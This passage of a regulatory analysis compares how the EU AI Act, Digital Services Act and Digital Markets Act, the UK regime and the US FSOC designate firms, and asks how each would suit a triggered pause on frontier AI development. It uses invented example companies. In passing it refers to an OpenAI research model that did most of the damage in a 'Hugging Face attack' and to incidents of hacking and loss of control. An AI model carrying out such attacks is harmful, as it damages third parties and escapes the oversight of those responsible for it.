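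The Commission has a better argument for models that companies use internally. Its guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, and Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* illustrates the boundary with two hypothetical companies. In the first, a financial firm's staff use an in-house model to prepare investment advice. The Act applies because the model is essential to the service clients receive, even though clients don't use the model themselves. In the second, employees use an in-house model to draft reports and summarise their work. This model is out of scope because no outside service depends on it and it does not affect individuals.

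Larkfield's fourth model, which only its staff use, is a borderline case. If it writes most of the code for the chat assistant, the Commission could call it essential to a service that Larkfield sells. Larkfield would reply that its engineers could write the code themselves, only more slowly. That reply becomes weaker as a developer's unreleased models do more of its work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that Article 2(8) exempts only activity before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, experiments and planning stay outside the Act, but a company that has started using a model in its own business has deployed it. Apollo concedes that the argument is harder to make for general-purpose models, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market. It omits "putting into service", the phrase that would most naturally cover a company's own use,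 and a developer could argue that lawmakers left it out on purpose.

Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, supports both sides. It exempts models that a company uses purely internally, under roughly the conditions in Weil's second example, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It then exempts models used before their market release solely for research, development and prototyping. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override the articles. Together, these sentences favour covering an unreleased model that does a developer's everyday work and exempting one used only in experiments. Although OpenAI's research model did the most damage, it would probably fall outside the Act on that reading.

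The Commission could more easily act on a model that was already on the EU market. The Next Web reported that the models in the Hugging Face attack included Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Article 2(8) excludes only what happens before a model is placed on the market, so it would not protect Sol if OpenAI had already placed it there. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed Sol's risks, without having to prove anything about the research model.

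Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the October inquiry as the first test of this question, and Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies. The answer matters for a triggered pause because developers usually have their most capable models in-house for some time before release, and a dangerous finding would probably come from one of these models. If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office may know from a notification that such a model is coming, but the developer would not have to give it a risk assessment until release.

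### Checking what providers declare

The Act relies on what providers declare, including their own compute estimates and the benchmark scores they submit in a rebuttal. Members of the European Parliament told the Commission in May that the rules were inadequate for models such as Mythos, Agence Europe reported. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, answered that from 2 August the Commission could demand information, gain access to models for evaluation and impose fines.

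Her answer addresses the legal gap but not the practical one. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe. The Next Web put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. The AI Office was adding 38 staff as enforcement began, Fortune (2026) reported, and it can now interview companies' employees. It also has the 60 experts of the scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists three new channels for outside reports: a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a way for companies that build on a model to report its provider.

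Some of these methods would work better than others against Quillon, the invented company that took Ardent over the threshold with extra training after release and told nobody. Companies that build on Ardent would notice that its reasoning had improved greatly, but they could not see how much compute Quillon had used. An engineer at Quillon would know, and could use the whistleblower tool. The AI Office could then demand Ardent's technical documentation, which has to state the training compute, and interview the staff who ran the training. If Quillon's records were unreliable, the AI Office could test the model and base its case on the model's abilities instead.

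The AI Office would find it much harder to check a company with no product on the market. Such a company has no customers to complain and no businesses building on its model, so the Office would depend almost entirely on employees willing to come forward.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Euronews (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" or focus solely on hacking and loss of control. The AI Office's October questions followed the headlines closely, though it also made about 30 copyright requests in August. Her concern is more serious for designation, because a widely used office model like Tally will cause no dramatic incident and its provider has no duty to notify. The Commission would have to look for such a model, and it has shown no public sign of doing so.

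## ChatGPT and very large online services under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission has publicly designated one AI product, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Act sets duties for online services that carry other people's content or help users find it. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes ChatGPT, designated on 31 August 2026, as the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier. The Commission added Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox on the same day, bringing the total to 28 services, according to The Brussels Times (2026).

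### The 45 million test

Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, covers online search engines and online platforms (services that make public what their users post or offer for sale). The strictest duties apply to a service with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, once the European Commission designates it as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. The Commission must adjust this threshold, which is about a tenth of the EU's population, if the population changes by 5% or more from its 2020 level. The population had grown by only 2.7 million by the time of the Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

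The AI Act's compute threshold creates a presumption that a provider can try to rebut, but under the DSA, having 45 million users is the legal test itself. A company can dispute the count or the type of service, but it cannot avoid designation by proving that its service is harmless. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), Amazon argued that online marketplaces do not create the systemic risks the law was written for. The EU's General Court dismissed the case, accepting that lawmakers could reasonably treat very large marketplaces as a source of such risks.

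The Commission gets most of its user figures from the companies. The European Commission's *DSA* explainer says platforms and search engines must publish these figures and update them at least every six months, even if they are far below the threshold. A sizeable service that publishes nothing is therefore already in breach. The Commission can also ask how a company calculated its figure, and it can rely on any other information it has. If it relies on other information, the company gets ten working days to comment before the decision.

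From four months after designation, the company must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections, public security and the wellbeing of minors. It must also commission independent audits and give outside researchers access to some of its data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

Designation can happen quickly. Amazon published its user figure on 17 February 2023, and the Commission sent it preliminary findings five days later. The Commission designated the first 19 services that April. Shein, an online marketplace, reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later.

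### Ten months for ChatGPT

ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI's published figures cover only people who use the chatbot's search feature. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the earliest two figures, and OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

| Six months to | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | When OpenAI published the figure |
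|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | by January 2025 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | April 2025 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 22 October 2025 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 27 April 2026 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | by November 2026 |

*ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe* (Gülen, 2025) reported the April 2025 figure, which was 3.7 million short of the threshold. Six months later the number had almost tripled, to 120 million. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still called a designation "hypothetical" because ChatGPT was not strictly a search service. Commission spokesman Regnier said officials were assessing the figure and that applying the DSA to large language models needed "case-by-case" analysis, GDN Online reported.

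The Commission then missed its own target of finishing its assessment in the first quarter of 2026. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, had told members of the European Parliament about that target on 2 February, according to Stieffatre (2026) in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*. In late April the German newspaper Handelsblatt expected a decision within days, Chandler (2026) noted in *European Commission Moving to Classify ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine'*. A week later, OpenAI published an even higher user figure and the Commission was still working on its assessment, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

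The European Commission designated ChatGPT a little over ten months after the first figure above the threshold of 45 million users. The new duties begin four months after the designation, "by January 2027" according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT search's six-month average passed the threshold between the end of March and the end of September 2025, so OpenAI will have had between 15 and 21 months above it before the strictest duties apply.

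The Commission does not appear to have explained the delay. User numbers were nearly three times the threshold from the start, so they cannot be the reason. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the only real legal question was whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. The US government was also pressing the EU over its regulation of American technology companies, but there is no clear public evidence that this slowed the decision.

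### A search engine that also chats

Article 3(j) defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. ChatGPT's search feature fits this fairly well, because it looks up current pages through outside search providers and links to them in its answers. Publishers can keep their sites out of it, but Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that Google also indexes only a fraction of the web, and that the words "in principle" allow for such gaps.

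Lawmakers anticipated services like ChatGPT in Recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer, and treats it as a possible search engine under the DSA. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024.

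But ChatGPT often answers from what its model learned in training, without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this also counts as search, because training compresses much of the internet into the model and people use it for the same reason they use a search engine. That stretches the definition considerably, since a model without web access doesn't search websites, and Article 3(q) counts people as users of a search engine only if they see information that the engine has indexed.

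The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts "including by searching the web", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). It had already used the word "hybrid" for Shein, which sells its own goods alongside those of outside traders. In both cases, one part of the service was enough for the Commission to list the service under its familiar name.

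The Digital Services Act also has a category for online platforms, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT partly fits it because users can build and share their own versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs. They wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. The Commission designated it only as a search engine. That was also the easier case to prove, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs. A Commission source told Stieffatre that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, as Grok is inside X. The category therefore depends on where a company puts its chatbot as well as on what the chatbot does.

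It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat's designation, which covers the social network but not private messages. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from the service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function could be one of those systems. The Commission said it can investigate the functions behind a designated service and any related systems. If it interprets this broadly, OpenAI would have to explain how its model's training and design affect what users see, in addition to any duties it has under the AI Act for the model itself.

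### Who counts as a user

OpenAI's decision to count only search users probably kept ChatGPT off the list in 2025. Since 41.3 million people in the EU used search, ChatGPT's total number of EU users was very likely already above the 45 million threshold. ChatGPT can also search without the user asking, so OpenAI could raise or lower its count by changing how often the chatbot searches, even if the total number of users stayed the same.

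Zalando, a German fashion retailer, took this kind of dispute to court. Like Shein, it sells both its own products and those of outside sellers, and only the outside sales make it a platform. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando estimated that the number who saw outside sellers' offers was well below the threshold. The General Court upheld the designation in September 2025, ruling that the Commission was entitled to count all visitors because Zalando could not show which of them had seen those offers.

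That puts the burden on the company that holds the data, and it gives companies with hybrid services a reason to keep good records. It might also have mattered to OpenAI if the Commission had contested its April 2025 figure. But OpenAI can presumably tell which conversations triggered a search, so it would have been in a stronger position than Zalando.

Small errors matter more for services close to the threshold. Roblox had reported 46.6 million users, according to Search Engine Journal, less than 4% above the threshold. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page gives its search engine 22.2 million EU users in the first half of 2026, plus or minus 1.6 million, or about 7%. If Roblox's count had been that uncertain, it would have been unclear whether the service belonged on the list. The law does not require companies to publish a margin of error, so a figure just above the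 threshold looks as reliable as one three times higher.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said it was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The company does not appear to have challenged the decision in court. EU law gives a company two months and ten days from notification to ask the General Court to annul a decision, so the deadline passed in November 2026. OpenAI could have filed a case that is not yet public, because the Court announces new cases with some delay.

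A lawsuit would not by itself have paused the duties. They continue to apply unless a judge suspends them, and a suspension can be short. In September 2023 Amazon won a temporary suspension of its duty to publish a database of the advertisements it shows, but the Court of Justice reversed this six months later, long before the judgment on Amazon's designation.

### Leaving the list

The Commission must end a designation if the service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, and the duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the company. This rule is firmer than the AI Act's, which leaves reassessment to the Commission's discretion.

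By November 2025 the European Commission had ended one designation, that of Stripchat, a live-streaming pornography site listed from December 2023 to May 2025. Because a designation ends only after a year below the user threshold, Stripchat's audience must have fallen below it by about May 2024, only weeks after its duties began. Those duties lasted until about September 2025, so the site was too small to qualify for nearly all of the time it was subject to them.

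The year-long wait looks wasteful for Stripchat, but it stops a service from moving on and off the list as its audience rises and falls. It would also be useful in a triggered pause. If a developer's numbers fell because it had stopped work, a similar rule would keep it on the list for at least sixteen months.

### Reach without capability

The European Commission describes the threshold as "exclusively based on reach". Reach suits a law about what large audiences see online, as well as the Digital Markets Act's user-number test for gatekeepers, which concerns businesses' access to customers. It is a poor measure of what an AI model can do. ChatGPT would stay on the list even if OpenAI ran it on a much weaker model. Duck.ai, a chatbot through which DuckDuckGo offers other companies' models, had about 0.6 million EU users in the first half of 2026, which is far below the threshold however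 capable those models are.

The models that most worried regulators in 2026 would not qualify as very large online services. Anthropic's Mythos was open only to selected partners, and the OpenAI research model behind much of the Hugging Face attack had no customers. A developer that withheld a model because it was dangerous would also keep it further below the user threshold.

The DSA's list would be the wrong one for a triggered pause because it would bind Zalando and Roblox but leave out Anthropic.

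## Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

Like the AI Act, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) relies on a presumption that companies can rebut. The European Commission has applied the DMA since 2023, so there is a record of which rebuttals it accepts and how courts have ruled on its decisions. Among other duties, gatekeepers must let users install other companies' apps, make some services work with rivals' products, and stop ranking their own products above competitors'. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

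### Three conditions and their numbers

Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) requires the Commission to designate a company as a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions. Each condition has numerical thresholds, and a company that reaches them is presumed to meet that condition.

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
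| It provides a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably will be in the near future | Both user numbers met in each of the last three financial years |

The service must also be one of ten types, which the Act calls core platform services. They are online intermediation services (such as app stores and marketplaces), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. AI models are not on the list, so the Commission could designate a developer as a gatekeeper only through a service built on its model.

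Under the DMA, the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper and lists which of its services are important gateways, and the main duties apply to each listed service. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn but has no such duties for its browser, Edge.

The Act also counts all companies under common control as one when applying its thresholds, and Article 13 forbids a company to split up its services to stay under them.

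### From notification to duties

A company that meets all the numerical thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. Once the Commission has complete information, it has 45 working days to decide whether to designate the company. The duties start six months after designation. If a company neither notifies the Commission nor answers its questions in time, the Commission can designate the company based on the information available.

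The Act began to apply on 2 May 2023, so the first notifications were due by 3 July. Seven companies notified, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Into the Final Stretch* (2023). The Commission adopted its decisions on 5 September and announced them the next day. It designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft for 22 services in total and required them to comply by March 2024, according to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023). The seventh company, Samsung, was not designated. Silicon UK's *TikTok Parent Loses Bid To Avoid EU ‘Gatekeeper’ Label* lists the services. Eight belong to Alphabet and one, TikTok, to ByteDance, and none is a cloud service or virtual assistant.

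The first duties took effect ten months after the Act began to apply, which is quick for a regulator. But because of the three-year condition, the Commission was dealing with companies that had been large for some time. A service that gained 100 million users last year would not trigger the full presumption for another two years. Frontier AI developers can become large much faster than that, so a list with the same condition would miss the newest ones.

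### What a rebuttal has to show

Article 3(5) lets a company argue that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the three conditions even though it reaches all the numerical thresholds. The company must submit its arguments with its notification and base them on the circumstances in which the service operates.

If the company's arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them within the same 45 working days. If they do, it can open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months, with preliminary findings after three. The burden of proof stays on the company throughout, and the Commission must designate it if it has not shown by the end of the investigation that it falls outside the conditions.

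Recital 23, in the Act's preamble, describes the arguments the Commission should consider. A company can point to how far its user numbers exceed the thresholds, how important its service is compared with others of the same type, and how long it has met the thresholds. It cannot argue that its conduct is economically efficient, or dispute how the Commission would define the market in an antitrust case. Apple, for instance, could not avoid designation by arguing that its control of the App Store makes apps safer and cheaper to distribute. The Commission similarly refuses to count safeguards when a developer tries to rebut the AI Act's presumption, so under both laws it considers a company's position before its behaviour.

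A company has no duties under the Digital Markets Act for a service while the Commission investigates its rebuttal, whereas the AI Act's duties for a model with systemic risk still apply while a rebuttal is under review. A company that secures an investigation therefore delays its duties by at least five months, even if its rebuttal fails. This is a good reason for the Commission to reject weak arguments early, and the reason would be stronger if the duty were to stop training.

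### TikTok's rebuttal

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, met the Act's numerical thresholds but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments without a market investigation. ByteDance sued in November 2023, and the General Court of the European Union ruled against it in July 2024 in the first judgment on the Act (*Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23*, 2024).

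Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* reports that the court requires a company to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question. Raising doubts is not enough. However, Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation* reports that the court held that companies are not limited to the types of argument in recital 23.

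The court held that the Commission could treat ByteDance's global market value, together with TikTok's many EU users, as a sign of the company's financial capacity and its potential to earn money from those users. It rejected ByteDance's argument that its impact on the EU market could not be significant because most of its market value came from China and its EU turnover was low.

ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because it had no ecosystem (a family of connected services that keeps users inside it), was smaller than its rivals, and had users who multi-homed, using several social networks at once. The court noted that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and that young users in particular spent more time on it than on other networks. On the third condition, ByteDance presented TikTok as a challenger to established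 companies. The court accepted that this had been true in 2018 but found that TikTok had since strengthened its position, even after Meta and YouTube launched competing short-video services.

ByteDance also argued that designating TikTok would undermine the Act's purpose by protecting dominant companies from a newer competitor. The court held that the Commission was right to disregard arguments about the Act's policy aims. ByteDance's argument had some merit, since compliance costs may well hurt a newcomer more than they hurt Meta. But if every company could argue that its own designation was bad policy, the Act's numerical thresholds would have little effect.

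ByteDance also compared its treatment with that of other companies. According to Noerr's *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, a company making such a comparison has to explain why the situations are comparable, especially if the services are of different types.

ByteDance appealed in September 2024, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, heard the case on 12 May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer told the 15 judges that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also used other platforms, so businesses could reach the same people elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

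On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended that it dismiss the appeal. He agreed that TikTok can be an important gateway even if people also use other networks. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that the judges follow such opinions in about four cases out of five and that a ruling was expected in the following months.

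According to *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), the opinion addresses only part of the appeal but clarifies the standard. Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling", with no easily identifiable weaknesses. Under Article 3(5), the Commission "may" open a market investigation, but he thinks that it must do so before rejecting arguments that meet this standard.

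Schrepel, a competition law scholar, criticizes the result. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. In ordinary EU competition law, the authority carries the burden of proof, and a company can bring new evidence to court. Under the DMA, the company carries the burden, and on Biondi's reading it must submit all its evidence with the notification. Schrepel shows convincingly that the standard doesn't come from competition law. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the competition cases he uses for comparison are about whether a company broke the law, and designation involves no such finding. The rule on evidence is harder to defend for AI models, because a developer that notifies before training can send only forecasts, and the best evidence about its model won't exist until later.

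ByteDance has had to comply with its gatekeeper duties while challenging its designation in court. In February 2024 the president of the General Court refused to suspend the designation, and by December 2026 the duties had applied for 33 months without a final judgment.

### Rebuttals that succeeded

The Commission has accepted many more rebuttals than the word "exceptionally" would suggest.

| Service | Decision | How the Commission decided |
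|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Refused, September 2023 | Without a market investigation; General Court upheld the refusal in July 2024 |
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted, September 2023 | Without a market investigation |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Accepted, February 2024 | After market investigations of about five months; General Court upheld the Edge decision in September 2026 |
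| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Accepted, May 2024 | Without a market investigation |
| X, the social network | Accepted, October 2024 | After a market investigation of five months |
| Apple Maps, Apple Ads | Accepted, February 2026 | Without a market investigation |

The table leaves out disputes over how to classify or count services. Even without them, the Commission has accepted rebuttals for at least twelve services, about half as many as it designated in the first round.

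In the Edge case, the court ruled that the Commission could find that Microsoft's browser was not an important gateway, even though it met the numerical thresholds and Microsoft installs and promotes it on Windows computers. In judging Edge's real importance to businesses, the Commission could consider that far fewer people used it than other browsers and that it runs on Blink, a browser engine Microsoft does not fully control, according to ABC Color's *Justicia europea avala excluir al navegador Edge de requisitos más duros* (2026).

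A service with more than 45 million users can avoid gatekeeper designation if its rivals are much bigger. TikTok made this kind of argument and failed, because a service half the size of Facebook is still very large. AI developers are likely to make similar arguments, as Larkfield did for its model Alder. If the AI Office follows the Commission's record under the DMA, it will accept many of these arguments, and it will need staff to assess them.

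Opera, a Norwegian browser maker that competes with Microsoft, brought the Edge case because it wanted the Commission to designate Microsoft for Edge, and Microsoft joined the case on the Commission's side, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026). Opera lost, but the court accepted that the decision affected it directly and individually, so it could sue. This could matter a great deal for a triggered pause, since a developer that had to stop could ask a court to review why a rival was not on the list. The remedy would be slow. Opera sued in July 2024, according to Clubic's *Opera perd son bras de fer contre Microsoft, Edge échappe au DMA*, and the judgment came 26 months later.

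### Designation below the numbers

Under Article 3(8), the Commission must designate a company that meets the three conditions even if it falls short of some of the quantitative thresholds. The Commission must then show that the conditions are met. It considers the company's size, its number of users, its advantages from data and scale, how hard it is for users to switch, and whether the company can use its strength in one business to help another. It must also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. It tries to send preliminary findings within six months and to finish within a year. If a company seriously and persistently obstructs the investigation, the Commission may designate it on the facts available.

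Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, was the first service the Commission listed in this way. The Commission opened the investigation in September 2023 and designated Apple as a gatekeeper for iPadOS in April 2024. The number of business users was eleven times the threshold, while the number of end users was slightly below the threshold but expected to rise. The Commission also found that Apple's users were locked in and that businesses needed access to them. The case was fairly easy because Apple was already a gatekeeper and the Commission had examined its operating system for phones.

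In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud providers in the EU. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that the Act should cover both, as PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (2026) reported. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) says that the services missed both the user and the revenue thresholds. The revenue claim is probably wrong, since the Act's financial test applies to the turnover or market value of the whole company, and Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers. These cases are harder because cloud providers sell mainly to other businesses, so a threshold of 45 million end users does not measure their importance well.

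Market share is a better measure of a cloud provider's power. AWS has about 30% of the European market and Azure 25%, according to Commission data in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Amazon said that European customers have plenty of choice and that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates cloud services. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud, the third-largest provider. AI developers would make the same complaint about any list that covered the two leading companies but left out a fast-growing third. Their complaint would be stronger if listed companies had to pause development when a trigger was met.

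By the end of November 2026 the investigations had taken longer than the year the Commission aims for. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that the Commission was set to designate both services, according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to Reuters, and that the decision was expected within weeks. In The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, the Commission said only that its assessments were continuing and it had taken no final decision. Even if it designates the services in December, the duties will start in June 2027 at the earliest, 19 months after the investigations opened. An authority that had to list an AI developer below its threshold could expect a similar wait, and it might know much less about the developer than the Commission knew about Amazon.

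The Act also lets the Commission designate a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably soon will. The Commission may apply only some of the duties to that company, such as letting businesses offer lower prices elsewhere, and those duties must be necessary to stop it from entrenching itself by unfair means. A frontier AI law could copy this for a small developer that is improving quickly. But the pause would have to be among the duties that apply, because a rising developer has the most to gain when the leaders stop.

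### Would the Act cover an AI assistant?

The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests or questions and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a table or places an order through another company's app would probably fit this definition, but one that only answers questions would not. Under the Act's annex, an assistant's business users are the developers who offer an application for it or make an existing one accessible through it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a chatbot has 10,000 such developers.

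ChatGPT could also qualify as a search engine, as it already does under the Digital Services Act. The Digital Markets Act's definition of search results includes "a direct answer". ChatGPT's search function passed the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users during 2025, and OpenAI's market value is far above the €75 billion threshold. The Act requires three financial years above the user thresholds, so if 2025 was the first, the third will end in December 2027. OpenAI would then have until the end of February 2028 to notify the Commission, and the duties would start around November 2028. The Commission could move sooner by opening an investigation under Article 3(8), but it would have to prove that the conditions were met.

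The Commission can affect AI assistants through services it has already designated. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival developers access to the Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses. That access would help Gemini's competitors without the Commission designating any assistant. Adding a new type of service, such as AI models, would take much longer because the law itself lists the ten types. The Commission can use delegated acts to update the methods for counting users, but not to change the list of types or the thresholds.

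### Review and removal

The Commission must review every gatekeeper at least every three years and look for new ones at least once a year. The first review of the six companies designated in September 2023 was due by September 2026. The Commission may also reconsider a designation at any time, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts have changed substantially or if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Gatekeepers' duties continue during the regular reviews.

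Meta asked the Commission in March 2024, when gatekeepers' duties began, to reconsider the listing of Marketplace, Facebook's classified advertising service, and took measures to limit sales by businesses. In April 2025 the Commission removed Marketplace from the list because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The Commission accepted the reduction, although Meta had brought it about, because less business use was a real change in the service. Meta remained a gatekeeper for its other services.

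The Act does not automatically remove a company from the gatekeeper list when its figures fall below the thresholds, so an authority with the same discretion over removal could keep a developer on its list throughout a triggered pause.

### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom does not use numerical thresholds to presume market power. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity. The company must have a worldwide turnover above £25 billion or a UK turnover above £1 billion, and the CMA must also show that it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, looking at least five years ahead.

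The CMA must investigate before every designation, and it normally has nine months to do so. It publishes a proposed decision for consultation before making a final one. The CMA opened an investigation into Google's search services in January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October. On 22 October it designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. Each case took about nine months, whereas a European designation based on numerical thresholds takes 45 working days.

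The duties take effect some time after designation. A European gatekeeper must comply with a fixed set of rules within six months of being designated. In the UK, the CMA consults further and then writes separate conduct requirements for each company. This lets it fit the rules to the company, but the approach would suit a duty to stop work at short notice only if the CMA had written that duty in advance.

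The British approach suits fast-changing products better because the CMA can decide exactly which activities to include. Its designation of Google covers the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but leaves out the separate Gemini assistant, which the CMA promised to keep under review. Under the DMA, the Commission would have to decide which of the ten types of service Gemini belonged to and then count its users.

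A UK designation lasts five years and then lapses unless the CMA investigates again and renews it. The CMA can end it earlier if a further investigation finds that the company no longer meets the test. A fall in the company's turnover would not end the designation by itself.

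## The US list of systemically important nonbank firms

Like the British authority, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) must investigate a company before designating it. Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the government rescued the insurer AIG. Section 113 of the Act lets FSOC place a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or a finance house, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A company designated this way is known as a systemically important financial institution (SIFI).

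FSOC has designated four companies. The last of them left in October 2018, and the list has been empty since then.

### The legal test

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) may designate a company on either of two grounds, according to its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could threaten that stability, even if the company is healthy. FSOC relied on the first ground for all four companies it has designated.

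The Act has no numerical threshold for size or risk, and it does not define a threat to financial stability. It does list what FSOC must consider:

- the company's leverage, meaning how much it has borrowed compared with its own capital
- its off-balance-sheet exposures
- its dealings with other significant financial companies
- its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and state and local governments, and as a source of ready cash for the financial system
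- its importance as a lender to low-income, minority or underserved communities
- how far it manages other people's assets rather than owning them, and how widely spread the owners are
- the nature, scope, size and mix of its activities, and how concentrated and interconnected they are
- how far other regulators already supervise it
- the amount and nature of its financial assets
- the amount and types of its liabilities, including its reliance on short-term funding
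- any other risk-related factors that FSOC considers appropriate

The Act does not assign weights to these factors. MetLife, the fourth company on the list, later relied on the open-ended last factor to win its case in court.

### Vote, hearing and court review

A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of FSOC's voting members, who are mostly the heads of the federal financial regulators. The Treasury Secretary, who chairs FSOC, must vote in favour and so has a veto.

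FSOC votes twice before designating a company. After the first vote, it sends the company a written proposal with its reasons. The company then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which FSOC must hold within another 30 days, and FSOC must decide within 60 days of the hearing. If FSOC votes to designate the company in the second vote, it gives the company written reasons and publishes them without the confidential parts.

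In an emergency, FSOC can skip the notice and hearing by the same two-thirds vote, but it must tell the company within 24 hours and offer it a hearing afterwards. FSOC has never used this power. A triggered pause would need a similar power to cover a developer the authority had overlooked.

A designated company has 30 days to sue. The court reviews whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test for US agency decisions, and can only uphold it or order FSOC to rescind it. Section 113 gives only the designated company this right to sue. A competitor that wanted FSOC to list another company would have no clear way to sue as Opera did over Microsoft's Edge browser.

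FSOC must re-evaluate each designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the legal test. Rescission also requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, so the company stays designated if FSOC is divided. Every five years, the company can contest its designation at an oral hearing.

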